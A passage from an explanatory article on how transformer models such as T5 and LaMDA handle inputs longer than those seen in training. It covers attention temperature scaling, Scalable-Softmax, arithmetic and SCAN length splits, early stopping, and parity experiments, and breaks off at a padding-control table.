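These assumptions partly conflict. The highest of 512 values drawn from a normal distribution is typically about three standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 15,000 is about four. The highest score can therefore stay the same on longer inputs only if the standard deviation shrinks or the top of the distribution departs from the normal curve.

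Let *L₀* and *σ₀* be the length and standard deviation in training, and *L* and *σ* the same quantities for the longer input. If the scores are normal, the sum at the bottom of the softmax is approximately L · exp(σ²/2τ²). With *m* as the highest score, the largest weight *P* is then

P ≈ exp(m/τ) / [L · exp(σ²/2τ²)]

Setting *P* equal to its value in training, and using the second assumption to keep *m* fixed, gives a quadratic equation for the temperature:

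Aτ² − Bτ + C = 0

where A = log L + log P, B = log L₀ + log P + σ₀²/2, and C = σ²/2. The solution is the larger of the two roots. A real root exists only if B² is at least 4AC. Otherwise, under these assumptions, no temperature can restore the largest weight, because sharpening also raises the weights of other high-scoring tokens.

The entropy formula needs only the first assumption. The entropy is approximately

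H ≈ log L − σ²/(2τ²)

Here log *L* is the entropy of perfectly even attention, and the second term is the reduction due to differences in the scores. Setting the entropies at the two lengths equal gives

τ ≈ σ / √[σ₀² + 2 log(L/L₀)]

If the standard deviation is 2 at both lengths, for example, going from 512 to 15,000 tokens requires a temperature of 0.61.

According to the entropy formula, if the standard deviation stays the same and the temperature stays at 1, entropy should rise by log(15,000/512), or 3.38. In the earlier measurements of Flan-T5-XL, it rose by 3.16 in topic retrieval, 3.57 in line retrieval and 2.88 in passkey retrieval. The increase in the number of tokens would therefore cause about this much flattening by itself.

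Both formulas usually give lower temperatures than the step-by-step search. Chi and colleagues found that attention in the first layer is flatter than in higher layers, so a temperature that suits the first layer makes attention too sharp in the rest. They suggest that future methods could adjust the temperature separately for each layer.

### Gains and losses

All three methods prevented the collapse in prediction. These are the perplexities of the adapted T5-XL:

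| Tokens | Unmodified | Matching largest weight | Matching entropy | Length-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.3 |
| 2,048 | over 1,000 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| 4,096 | over 1,000 | 31.6 | 38.4 | 31.7 |
| 8,192 | over 1,000 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| 15,000 | over 1,000 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 45.8 |

The temperature limited the harm from long inputs, but perplexity still tended to rise with length, when it should fall if a model makes good use of the extra text.

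Chi and colleagues call the length-only rule less robust, mainly because perplexity jumped to 246 when they used it with T5-XXL at 8,192 tokens. But with T5-XL, the rule had the lowest average perplexity of the three. They also caution that perplexity is a poor guide to how well a model uses a long text in practice, and Zhao and colleagues report that several other studies reached the same conclusion.

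The retrieval tasks showed a clearer difference between the methods. These are the average accuracies over 16 settings:

| Model | Unmodified | Matching largest weight | Matching entropy | Length-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 76% | 92% | 48% | 76% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87% | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 97% | 98% | 92% | 97% |

Matching the largest weight raised Flan-T5-Large's accuracy from 9% to 85% on the longest passkey test, and Flan-T5-XL's from 26% to 62% on 680 lines. However, it lowered Flan-T5-Large's accuracy on topic retrieval with 15 topics from 97% to 86%. Matching entropy caused much larger drops, from 97% to zero for Flan-T5-Large on 20 topics and from 82% to 58% even for Flan-T5-XXL on 680 lines. Chi and colleagues argue that retrieval depends on a few important tokens, which the largest weight reflects better than a measure of the whole distribution.

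The gains were smaller when the model had to answer a question from 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. With 30 documents, or about 5,000 tokens, matching the largest weight raised the average accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 46.5% to 50.3%. The improvement depended on where the right document was:

| Place of the right document among 30 | Unmodified Flan-T5-XL | Matching largest weight |
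|---|---|---|
| 1st | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5th | 44.6% | 49.1% |
| 10th | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| 15th | 39.9% | 44.9% |
| 20th | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| 25th | 46.4% | 49.1% |
| 30th | 54.8% | 55.7% |

Language models often do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Chi and colleagues suggest that dispersed attention may help explain this, because a passage in the middle has competing text on both sides. The larger gains in the middle fit this idea but are weak evidence for it. All the tokens in an input compete in the same softmax, so a passage in the middle has no more competitors than one at the end. The explanation therefore also needs heads with a position bias against the middle. Scores in the middle also started lowest, so they had the most room to improve.

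Sharpening attention with a lower temperature sometimes reduced accuracy when the right document was at the beginning or end of the input. When it came last, the accuracy of Flan-T5-XXL fell from 61.2% to 59.1%. Chi and colleagues think some heads already favored the end of the input, and that the lower temperature made them too selective.

In code completion, the question is whether a longer input is worth using at all. Chi and colleagues compared their methods with truncation, which here meant giving CodeT5+ only the last 768 tokens. The percentages of exactly matching lines were:

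| Tokens of preceding code | Unmodified | Matching largest weight | Length-only rule | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,999 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| 3,000–3,999 | 11.3 | 21.7 | 22.1 | 19.3 |
| 6,000–6,999 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.4 |
| 10,000–10,999 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 |
| 14,000–14,999 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The repaired model does much better than the unmodified one, but it beats truncation, which discards most of the file, by only one to four percentage points up to about 7,000 tokens. On longer inputs, matching the largest weight does worse than truncation, and the length-only rule does no better than truncation at most lengths. On a second measure, which gives credit for nearly correct lines, truncation catches up at around 6,000 tokens.

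Truncation is hard to beat at predicting the next line of a program, because that line usually depends on the lines just before it. In another test, the model must find the number returned by a function far back in the code, and truncation would usually remove that function. On this test, matching the largest weight raised CodeT5+'s score from zero to 87%, and the length-only rule raised it to 85%.

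### Length-dependent temperature in later models

Chi and colleagues applied the temperature to models that were already trained. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) built a similar adjustment into training. Scalable-Softmax multiplies each attention score by *s* · log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the softmax and *s* is a number that each head learns. This is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/(*s* · log *n*). If *s* is 1/log 512, the result is the length-only rule for a training length of 512.

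Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a model with a separate learned multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. After about 52 billion tokens of training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. With Scalable-Softmax, a token whose score exceeds all others by more than 1/s keeps most of the attention however many tokens there are. If all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, attention spreads out.

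Nakanishi then trained 162-million-parameter models with RoPE on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on longer ones. He inserted a sentence such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422" into a long text and asked the model for the number. With Scalable-Softmax, the model usually found it in texts about ten times its pretraining length, while the standard model failed on all but short texts. For these tests, Nakanishi also slowed RoPE's rotations without retraining, which hurt the standard model even on short inputs. Part of the difference may come from this change, because Scalable-Softmax made the model more tolerant of it as well as of extra tokens.

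Adding Scalable-Softmax to a finished model helped much less. Retrieval improved but stayed well below that of the model trained with it from the start, and predictions in short contexts got worse. This is probably because *s* started at 0.168, which multiplies scores by about 1.5 at 10,000 tokens but by only 0.4 at 10 tokens, so it flattens attention at the beginning of every text. Chi and colleagues avoided this by leaving the temperature unchanged up to the training length. Switching to Scalable-Softmax for the last eighth of pretraining brought prediction close to that of the best model, but not retrieval.

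Dispersed attention also occurs with position encodings other than the T5 bias. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) compared several encodings on passkey retrieval with and without Scalable-Softmax, and found that Scalable-Softmax improved length generalization for nearly all of them. The encodings still differed from one another, so dispersed attention and the limits of the encoding seem to be partly separate problems. YaRN (2023), a method for extending the context of models that use RoPE, combines a change to the encoding with a softmax temperature, as Zhao and colleagues describe.

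Meta adopted the idea in Llama 4, released in 2025. *llama 4*, a page of notes on the models, quotes a passage describing "inference time temperature scaling of attention", meaning that the adjustment happens when the model is in use. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the Scout model, which Meta designed for long inputs, combines this scaling with RoPE layers and layers without position encoding. Any success on long inputs therefore can't be attributed to temperature scaling alone.

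### A 2025 test in both directions

A lower temperature can help when an input is too long. A 2025 study of code completion found that models with the T5 bias also fail on inputs shorter than those in training. Dispersed attention cannot explain this second failure.

Cooper, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of Transformer Models to Code Completions of Different Lengths*, trained 32 small encoder-decoder models from scratch. They compared the T5 bias, ALiBi, sinusoidal encoding and xPOS, a variant of RoPE that weakens attention with distance. For each encoding and each of two programming languages, they trained one model on short functions, one on medium, one on long and one on a mixture. Every training set had 280,000 examples, each with 11 missing tokens for the model to fill in. The training sets were meant to differ only in the amount of surrounding code.

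The T5 bias had the best scores overall, but they fell sharply at unfamiliar lengths. These are its exact-match percentages for Java:

| Trained on | Tested on short (6–96 tokens) | Tested on medium (97–180) | Tested on long (181–1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Long | 1.4 | 11.3 | 17.0 |
| Mixture | 19.1 | 17.6 | 18.6 |

The position encoding may partly explain the drop from short to long. Few pairs of tokens in the short functions are more than 90 tokens apart, so the last bucket of the T5 bias probably got little training, unlike in Google's T5.

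The drop from long to short is harder to attribute to position, because long functions contain all the distances found in short ones and attention over fewer tokens is sharper. Yet the model trained on long functions got only 1.4% of the short examples right. It may have learned to rely on cues that short functions lack, such as similar statements elsewhere in the same function. Short and long functions are also different kinds of code, so the experiment does not test length alone.

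Mixing the lengths solved the problem for Java, where the mixed model matched or beat the specialized ones on all three tests with the same number of training examples. It worked less well for Python. The mixed model with the T5 bias got 12.2% of the long Python examples right, compared with 20.7% for the model trained only on long functions and 3.1% for the one trained only on short functions.

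## Can T5 learn a task from short examples and do longer ones?

T5 usually can't. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5 to add numbers of up to 15 digits, and it scored zero on 20-digit numbers. A model with 3 billion parameters did add 60-digit numbers after training on up to 50 digits, but smaller models were erratic. On the different task of turning commands into sequences of actions, the largest T5 models did worst.

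T5's pretraining length can't explain its failure at 20 digits. In the format Nogueira and colleagues used for this test, a 20-digit problem is about 310 characters long, so it has at most about 310 tokens, well under the pretraining length of 512. Pretraining covered all the distances between those tokens, and attention is spread over only about a third more tokens than in a 15-digit problem.

### Addition and subtraction

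A typical question was "What is 52 plus 148?", to which T5 had to reply "200". Only exact matches counted. T5 normally splits numbers into tokens irregularly, so "132" might become "1" and "32" while "232" becomes "23" and "2". Nogueira and colleagues therefore tried several ways of writing numbers. These are the results for T5-Base after fine-tuning on only 1,000 addition problems:

| Format | How 832 looks | Accuracy on addition |
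|---|---|---|
| Plain | 832 | Zero from 5 digits up |
| Spaced | 8 3 2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| Spaced, padded with zeros | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, then fails at 20 |
| Powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | Near 100% up to 15 digits |
| Short powers of ten | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Near 100% up to 15 digits |

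The training and test problems in this table had the same maximum length, so the failures are not failures of length generalization. They show how hard it is for T5 to work out a digit's place value from its position alone. In the last two formats, a label next to each digit gives its place, such as "10e2" for the hundreds. Training on 10 million examples also solved the problem. Nearly every format then passed 99.9% on numbers of up to 30 digits, and even plain numbers reached about 98%.

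To test longer numbers, Nogueira and colleagues used the short powers of ten. For each training set, they chose a number of digits at random, from two up to the maximum, and then drew two numbers of that length, so every length was equally common. For the test sets, they drew numbers evenly from the whole range up to 60 digits. About 90% of such numbers have exactly 60 digits, and almost all the rest have 59 or 58. Each model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 128 problems.

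After training on up to 50 digits, the models had these accuracies on the 60-digit test:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Addition, digits reversed | Subtraction, digits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small (60 million) | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T5-Base (220 million) | 86.2% | 64.1% | 0% | 0% |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 44.2% | 37.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| T5-3B | 98.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 86.5% |

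When trained on problems with up to 60 digits, every model from T5-Base upward scored at least 94% on all four tasks, so the smaller models could learn to handle numbers this long.

The reversed columns are surprising because reversing the digits took T5-Base from 86% to zero. A model that writes the lowest digit first can add as people do, from right to left, and needs only one column and one carry at a time, whereas a model that writes the highest digit first has to work out every carry before it writes anything.

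T5-3B succeeded at 60 digits after training on 50, but that is only a fifth longer, and it scored zero when it trained on 15 digits and was tested on 20. The smaller models' results depend heavily on chance. Changing the random seed for the training problems moved accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points, so T5-Base may have beaten T5-Large by luck. Nogueira and colleagues write that models hardly extrapolate when trained on fewer than 50 digits, but a T5-Large trained on up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of the 60-digit problems right at various points in its training, which is about as good as the T5-Large in the table.

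T5-Large did about equally well on 60-digit numbers whether it was trained on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million examples. As training continued, accuracy on familiar lengths always rose to 100%, but accuracy on longer numbers eventually began to fall, at a step that differed greatly between seeds. A developer who checks a model only on familiar lengths would therefore not notice when it gets worse on longer ones.

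T5 could fail on shorter numbers too. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5-Base on 100,000 problems in which about 90% of the numbers had 60 digits. It scored 100% on similar problems but 1.4% on a test with equal shares of every length from 2 to 60. About 1.7% of the problems in that test have 60 digits, so the model may have solved almost nothing else. Cooper and colleagues' code-completion models also did badly on short functions after training on long ones.

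### Commands and database queries

SCAN is an artificial dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It pairs commands for an imaginary robot with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In its length split, the 16,990 training commands need at most 22 actions, and the 3,920 test commands need between 24 and 48.

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020), Furrer, van Zee and colleagues fine-tuned all five sizes of T5 on SCAN. They also trained a T5-Small from random starting parameters to see what pretraining contributed. The table compares the length split with another test, in which "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself and the model is tested on longer commands that contain it.

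| Model | Length split | New uses of "jump" |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, no pretraining | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| T5-Small | 10.9% | 84.1% |
| T5-Base | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| T5-Large | 5.2% | 98.3% |
| T5-3B | 3.3% | 99.0% |
| T5-11B | 2.0% | 98.3% |

Pretraining nearly solved the "jump" test but lowered accuracy on longer outputs, where the biggest models did worst. The exact trend is uncertain because Furrer and colleagues ran each model larger than T5-Base only once on these two tests. They expected this to matter little, since the models they ran five times gave fairly consistent results. But T5's accuracy on long additions varied so much between seeds that the differences between 5.2%, 3.3% and 2.0% may be due to chance, though the drop from 19.4% to 2.0% is harder to explain that way.

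The length split also tests more than length, because one type of command never appears in training. "Run around right" means turning right and running, four times over, which is eight actions. "Run around right thrice" is therefore 24 actions, two more than the training limit. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this type. A model that solved all the other commands and none of these would score about 20%, close to the 19.4% that T5-Small scored without pretraining.

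Furrer and colleagues found a similar limit on CFQ, a dataset of questions to turn into database queries. On its hardest splits, which test new combinations of familiar parts, pretraining raised T5-Small's average accuracy from 21.4% to 28.0%, and T5-11B reached 40.9%. But on one of these splits, pretraining improved T5-Small's accuracy only at lengths that occurred in training. Beyond the longest training examples, accuracy was zero with or without pretraining.

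T5 did better on questions written by people. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and Spider, which covers many different databases. They compared ordinary splits with splits by length:

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary split | Length split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | T5-Base | 92.9% | 39.1% |
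| GeoQuery | T5-3B | 93.2% | 36.8% |
| Spider | T5-Base | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| Spider | T5-3B | 85.6% | 56.7% |

Part of the drop on Spider comes from unfamiliar symbols rather than length. In its length split, 27% of the test examples need a symbol, such as a column name, that never appears in the training queries, compared with 6% in the ordinary split. In GeoQuery's length split, only 4% do, so unfamiliar symbols can explain little of the drop there.

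The tests also differ in what is longer. Longer additions have longer inputs and outputs. In SCAN, only the outputs are longer. Most test commands have eight or nine words, but so do many training commands, such as "turn opposite left twice and turn opposite right twice", which needs only eight actions. Shaw and colleagues split Spider by question length, and GeoQuery apparently by the length of the database query that T5 had to write. The parity task, which LaMDA models failed, has a longer input but a one-word answer.

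### Stopping too early

A model that writes an answer token by token must also end it, which it does by producing a special end-of-sequence token. If every training answer ends within 22 actions, the model may learn to stop by then regardless of the command.

Newman and colleagues tested this on SCAN with small models that they trained from scratch. They trained some in the usual way and others without any end-of-sequence tokens. They then made both kinds continue past the right length and cut the output at the best place, so that only the content counted. To deal with the missing "around ... thrice" commands, they also made new splits with higher limits on the training outputs. These are the results for their Transformers, which used the sinusoidal position encoding:

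| Longest training output | Model decides when to stop | Same model, correct length supplied | Trained without end tokens, correct length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 40 actions | 0% | 97% | 100% |

The Transformers could often continue correctly but stopped too soon. Training them without end tokens added only a few more points of accuracy. It made much more difference for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state. With the 22-action limit, supplying the correct length raised an ordinary LSTM only from 16% to 18%, while an LSTM trained without end tokens reached 61%. The ordinary LSTM's internal state stopped changing once the end token became the most likely choice, so the model repeated itself or wrote unrelated actions when forced to continue.

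This explains the problem more than it solves it, because a model without an end token needs an outside signal to stop. It also may not apply to every task, since Newman and colleagues found no consistent benefit from leaving out end tokens in German-to-English translation.

Some evidence suggests that T5 itself stops early. Shaw and colleagues report that on the length splits, T5's outputs were hardly longer than the longest ones in training. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) attributes the stopping problem in Transformers to absolute position encodings. Models with a relative encoding did far better on Newman and colleagues' SCAN splits, and even beat models trained without end tokens. But T5 also has a relative encoding, so that alone is evidently not enough.

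Nogueira and colleagues argue that T5's errors in addition did not come from ending its answers too early. They trained T5-Large on up to 30 digits and gave it a 60-digit problem whose answer had 61 digits. The model wrote the place labels correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skipped ten digits to 10e27, then continued correctly to 10e0 and stopped where it should. The same kind of skip occurred in other model sizes and with other training lengths.

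The output still had 51 digits, more than the 31 in the longest possible training answer, so the model had not learned a fixed limit. But the labels in this format count down to 10e0, so the model can see when to stop. SCAN has no such countdown. When the digits are reversed, the labels count up instead, and Nogueira and colleagues suspect that T5 stops at the highest place it saw in training, which would explain why reversing the digits did so much harm. Early stopping is a good explanation for SCAN and perhaps for reversed addition, but it can't explain a skip in the middle of a number.

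### Memorized places and pretraining

A model could also learn separately what to do at each place in a number, without learning a rule that works at every place. Nogueira and colleagues suggest something like this for the zero-padded format, in which digits with the same place value always have the same position. The failure on shorter numbers after training on mostly 60-digit ones also suggests this, since a general rule for adding columns would work on shorter numbers too.

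The place labels may add to the problem. A model fine-tuned on 15-digit numbers never sees the label 10e17 in training, but 20-digit problems include it. A model trained on 50 digits has seen many more labels and may extend the pattern more easily. This explanation fits the score of zero at 20 digits and T5-3B's success at 60, but Nogueira and colleagues did not test it, and they do not explain the skips.

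For SCAN, Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for each other. A model that represents "jump" and "walk" similarly can use "jump" in the same commands as "walk", which would explain the excellent results on the "jump" test. But knowing that two verbs are similar doesn't help it write 40 actions instead of 20. This explains why pretraining didn't improve the length results, but not why it made them worse. They leave open whether pretraining does harm.

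One possible reason is that T5's pretraining outputs were short. T5 wrote only the missing 15% of each passage, which is about 77 tokens of a 512-token sequence, plus markers for the gaps. A SCAN answer with 48 actions is probably longer than that, because T5's vocabulary splits names like LTURN into more than one token. Pretraining may have biased the model toward short outputs, though Furrer and colleagues did not examine this.

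In arithmetic, pretraining helped at lengths seen in training. Pretrained models needed about a tenth as many examples to master 60-digit addition as models without pretraining. After training on 1,000 examples of 15-digit addition, a pretrained T5-Base reached 99.3% accuracy, while one without pretraining scored zero. The pretrained model also reached 97.6% in base 19, which almost certainly didn't appear in its pretraining text, so it was not just recalling sums. But Nogueira and colleagues didn't test how pretraining affects T5's accuracy on numbers longer than those in training, the comparison that matters for SCAN.

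### Later results on SCAN

Newer pretrained models have done little better with the same method. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two open models from 2024 on SCAN's length split. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) got 11.9% right, and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) got 18.4%. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each training command and learns from each answer's score. This raised the best results to 23.4% and 22.7%, but accuracy still fell as the outputs got longer.

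These scores are again close to the 20% that a model would get without solving any "around ... thrice" commands. But the answers were often nearly right. Llama's answers matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions on average, though only 23% were entirely correct. An answer that stops after 27 of 30 actions would get 90% on this measure, so early stopping may still be part of the problem.

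Other methods have solved SCAN's length split by giving the model more help with structure. Shaw and colleagues combined T5 with a program that derives grammar rules from the training examples, such as "to do X thrice, write X three times". T5 answers only when the rules don't cover a command. The method works best on language as regular as SCAN's, where it scored 100% on the length split. On GeoQuery's length split, it raised the score from T5-Base's 39.1% to 52.2%. On Spider's, it made no difference because the rules covered none of the test questions.

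Prompting can also provide the structure. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that large language models can solve SCAN without fine-tuning, using 8 examples of breaking up a command and 14 of translating the parts. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the procedure with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and finally "walk twice". At each step, its input includes its earlier answers. The prompts use Python notation to save space. This notation can express repetition as multiplication, so the model may not have had to write out every action, which would avoid much of the difficulty with long outputs.

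*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a system that learned from randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. It got 99.6% of SCAN right and was nearly perfect on every split, but it needs a specification of the grammar. In the same experiments, Transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on longer outputs.

### Later results on addition

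Progress on addition has been greater, though mostly with small models built for the purpose. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus embeddings, which give each digit a learned vector for its place in its number. The researchers write numbers with the lowest digit first, so the ones digits of both numbers and of the answer share one vector, the tens digits share another, and so on. The model can then find digits in the same place without counting.

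Like the labels in Nogueira and colleagues' format, these vectors mark each digit's place, but they don't lengthen the text. McLeish and colleagues also trained the vectors needed for longer numbers by starting the count at a random value from 1 to 100 during training, with the same start for all the numbers in a batch. The places in a 20-digit number could then be numbered 1 to 20 or 100 to 119, so the model learned to use 119 vectors without training on a number longer than 20 digits. In the tests, the count always started at 1.

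After training on 20 million problems of up to 20 digits, a standard Transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input into later layers again and ran the same layers more than once. These figures are averages over three runs, which makes them more reassuring than T5's results, which varied widely between seeds. The models could handle up to 120 digits, about the limit set by the random starting values. They also learned subtraction together with addition, and extrapolated on both.

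Results were weaker on other tasks. With Abacus embeddings, models multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits almost perfectly, but they had trained on those lengths. For sorting, McLeish and colleagues trained models on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. On lists of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each, the best model got 4.5% right. All of these models started from scratch and learned only such tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a model that also has to handle ordinary language.

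*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that length generalization in addition and multiplication improved with longer training, whereas T5's got worse late in fine-tuning. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses binary addition as its main test, training on fewer than 20 digits and testing on up to 60. It notes, however, that standard Transformers still struggle with this task unless the input labels the place of each digit.

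## What did the LaMDA experiments find?

In 2022, Anil and colleagues at Google fine-tuned LaMDA models on short problems and found that the models failed on longer ones, even when they wrote out their intermediate steps. The largest model did much better without fine-tuning when its prompt included a few short worked examples. The researchers also tested whether LaMDA's position encoding, the T5 bias, caused the failures. Correcting for it helped, but the fine-tuned models still did badly on longer inputs.

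### Parity and variable assignment

In the parity task, the model answers 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has four ones, so the answer is 0.

In Boolean variable assignment, the model has to predict what the last line of a short Python program prints. For example:

```
p = True
q = False
q = p or q
r = False
p = not q
print(p)
```

The third line makes q true and the fifth makes p false, so the program prints False. The line about r doesn't affect the answer. Anil and colleagues generated two kinds of programs. "Chain-like" programs have two or three variables and almost no unnecessary lines. "Diverse" programs have four to ten variables, use ten kinds of operation, and can contain many lines that don't affect the answer.

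Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, to give the answer directly. For parity, the training strings had 10 to 21 bits according to the main text, but 3 to 20 according to the appendix. The test strings had 3 to 40 bits, so this discrepancy matters mainly for the shortest ones. The chain-like programs had 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing.

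### Larger models did no better

All four models were nearly perfect on lengths seen in training but lost accuracy quickly on longer ones. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time. Model size made little difference, even though the largest model has about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. The results appear only as graphs, without exact figures.

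To test how much the models had learned about running programs, Anil and colleagues trained another model on programs with their lines in random order. Without the correct order, a model cannot work out the answer step by step and can only use statistical clues, such as which operations appear. On longer programs, the models trained on intact programs did no better than this one.

Pretraining seems to have helped little. In early experiments, models trained from scratch often did about as well as pretrained ones, both on inputs of familiar length and on longer ones.

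The training settings mattered much more. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on parity with six combinations of batch size and learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The loss on familiar lengths was about the same each time, but accuracy on longer strings varied greatly. As with T5-Large on addition, success on familiar lengths did not predict success on longer ones. Larger learning rates did best, so the main experiments used the largest ones that kept training stable, and the models still failed on longer inputs.

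### Counting instead of tracking

One test fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. Models with 422 million and 1 billion parameters scored 100% on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the range used in fine-tuning. Outside that range, they did no better on average than guessing.

Unfamiliar distances cannot explain this. The number of steps cannot fully explain it either, because the models also failed on strings with five ones, which need fewer changes of state than any string in fine-tuning.

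Outside the familiar range, a model tended to give the same answer to every string with far more ones than zeros. If that answer is "odd", the model is right about all strings with 25 ones and wrong about all those with 26. Accuracy therefore swung between nearly 100% and zero as the number of ones rose.

Anil and colleagues conclude that the models counted the ones and learned which counts go with which answer, instead of tracking whether the count so far was odd or even. Attention is well suited to counting because it averages over tokens. If a head attends equally to all 30 bits of a string, its output can reveal the share of ones, and later layers can learn that 10 out of 30 means "even" and 11 means "odd". Learning the answers for 10 to 20 ones doesn't teach a model the answer for 21. This would also explain the failure on longer strings. A random 40-bit string has about 20 ones, but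 a 20-bit string has that many only if every bit is a one. The evidence for this shortcut is the pattern of errors; Anil and colleagues did not examine the attention weights directly.

Later experiments fit this explanation. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, a 2026 paper, compared parity with tasks that depend on a count or a majority. Transformers kept at least 96.8% accuracy on longer strings in the majority tasks and did similarly well in the counting tasks. On parity, they failed to generalize to longer strings, and in some versions of the task they fell short of 100% even on lengths within the training range.

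In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) separated input length from the number of relevant bits in another way. They used special tokens to mark the few relevant bits among the many in each input. They trained small models from scratch on inputs of 20 to 50 tokens, using RoPE and skipping some position numbers so that the models were also trained on large distances between positions. Models trained with up to eight relevant bits were almost perfect on inputs of 500 tokens, as long as the number of relevant bits stayed within the training range. With more relevant bits, accuracy fell rapidly, even on inputs of lengths seen in training.

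Shortcuts can also cause failure without any change in length. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studied a task in which several paths lead away from one starting point and the model must write out the path to a given goal. In training, the model always sees the correct earlier points, so it can predict nearly every next point by looking up a single connection. It never learns to choose the right path at the start, so in tests it chooses at random. Hiding some of the earlier points during training made the task learnable on small graphs.

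### Why the number of program lines matters less

For programs, the best predictor of errors was the length of the longest chain of assignments that the answer depends on. In the example above, the final value of p depends on q, which depends on the first value of p, so the chain has three assignments although the program has five.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a 255-million-parameter model on diverse programs of up to 16 lines and tested it on programs of up to 32. On programs with 20 operations, five more than the longest in training, accuracy for chains of a given length was about the same as on programs in general. The model also learned to handle short chains first, even in programs with many lines.

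This suggests that the model may run a program in rounds rather than line by line, first working out all the values that depend on nothing else, then all the values that depend on those, and so on. Extra lines would then add rounds only if they lengthened the chain of dependencies. In chain-like programs, almost every new line affects the answer, which would explain why accuracy fell so quickly there. The result is also evidence against position being the main problem for programs, because the 20-operation programs had more tokens than any in fine-tuning, though the increase from 15 operations to 20 is modest.

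### Fine-tuning with a scratchpad

A scratchpad should discourage the counting shortcut, because the model has to write down the state after each step. For parity, each entry in the scratchpad gives the parity of the bits so far. For programs, the model copies the code and, after each line, adds a comment with the variable's new value.

Theoretical work confirms that such steps make parity easier to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for parity with intermediate steps than without them. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. To find the parity of ten particular bits in a longer string, a model needs all ten, because even when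 nine are known, the answer depends entirely on the tenth. With a scratchpad, each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit.

With scratchpads, the fine-tuned LaMDA models were again nearly perfect on familiar lengths but failed on longer ones. This was disappointing because Nye and colleagues had reported modest success with scratchpads on longer addition problems.

### The padding control

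Anil and colleagues first considered two explanations: the model's tendency to end its answer at a familiar length, as in the SCAN experiments, and the T5 bias.

To write each scratchpad entry, a model must read the corresponding bit of the input. If each bit is one token, that bit is as many tokens back as the string is long. A model fine-tuned on strings of up to 20 bits therefore learns to attend at most about 20 tokens back, but a 40-bit string requires attending 40 tokens back. The T5 bias uses a different learned number for that distance. The model learned this number from ordinary text during pretraining, but fine-tuning did not teach it to use the number for this task.

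Anil and colleagues removed this difference with padding, meaning dummy tokens that carry no information:

| | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
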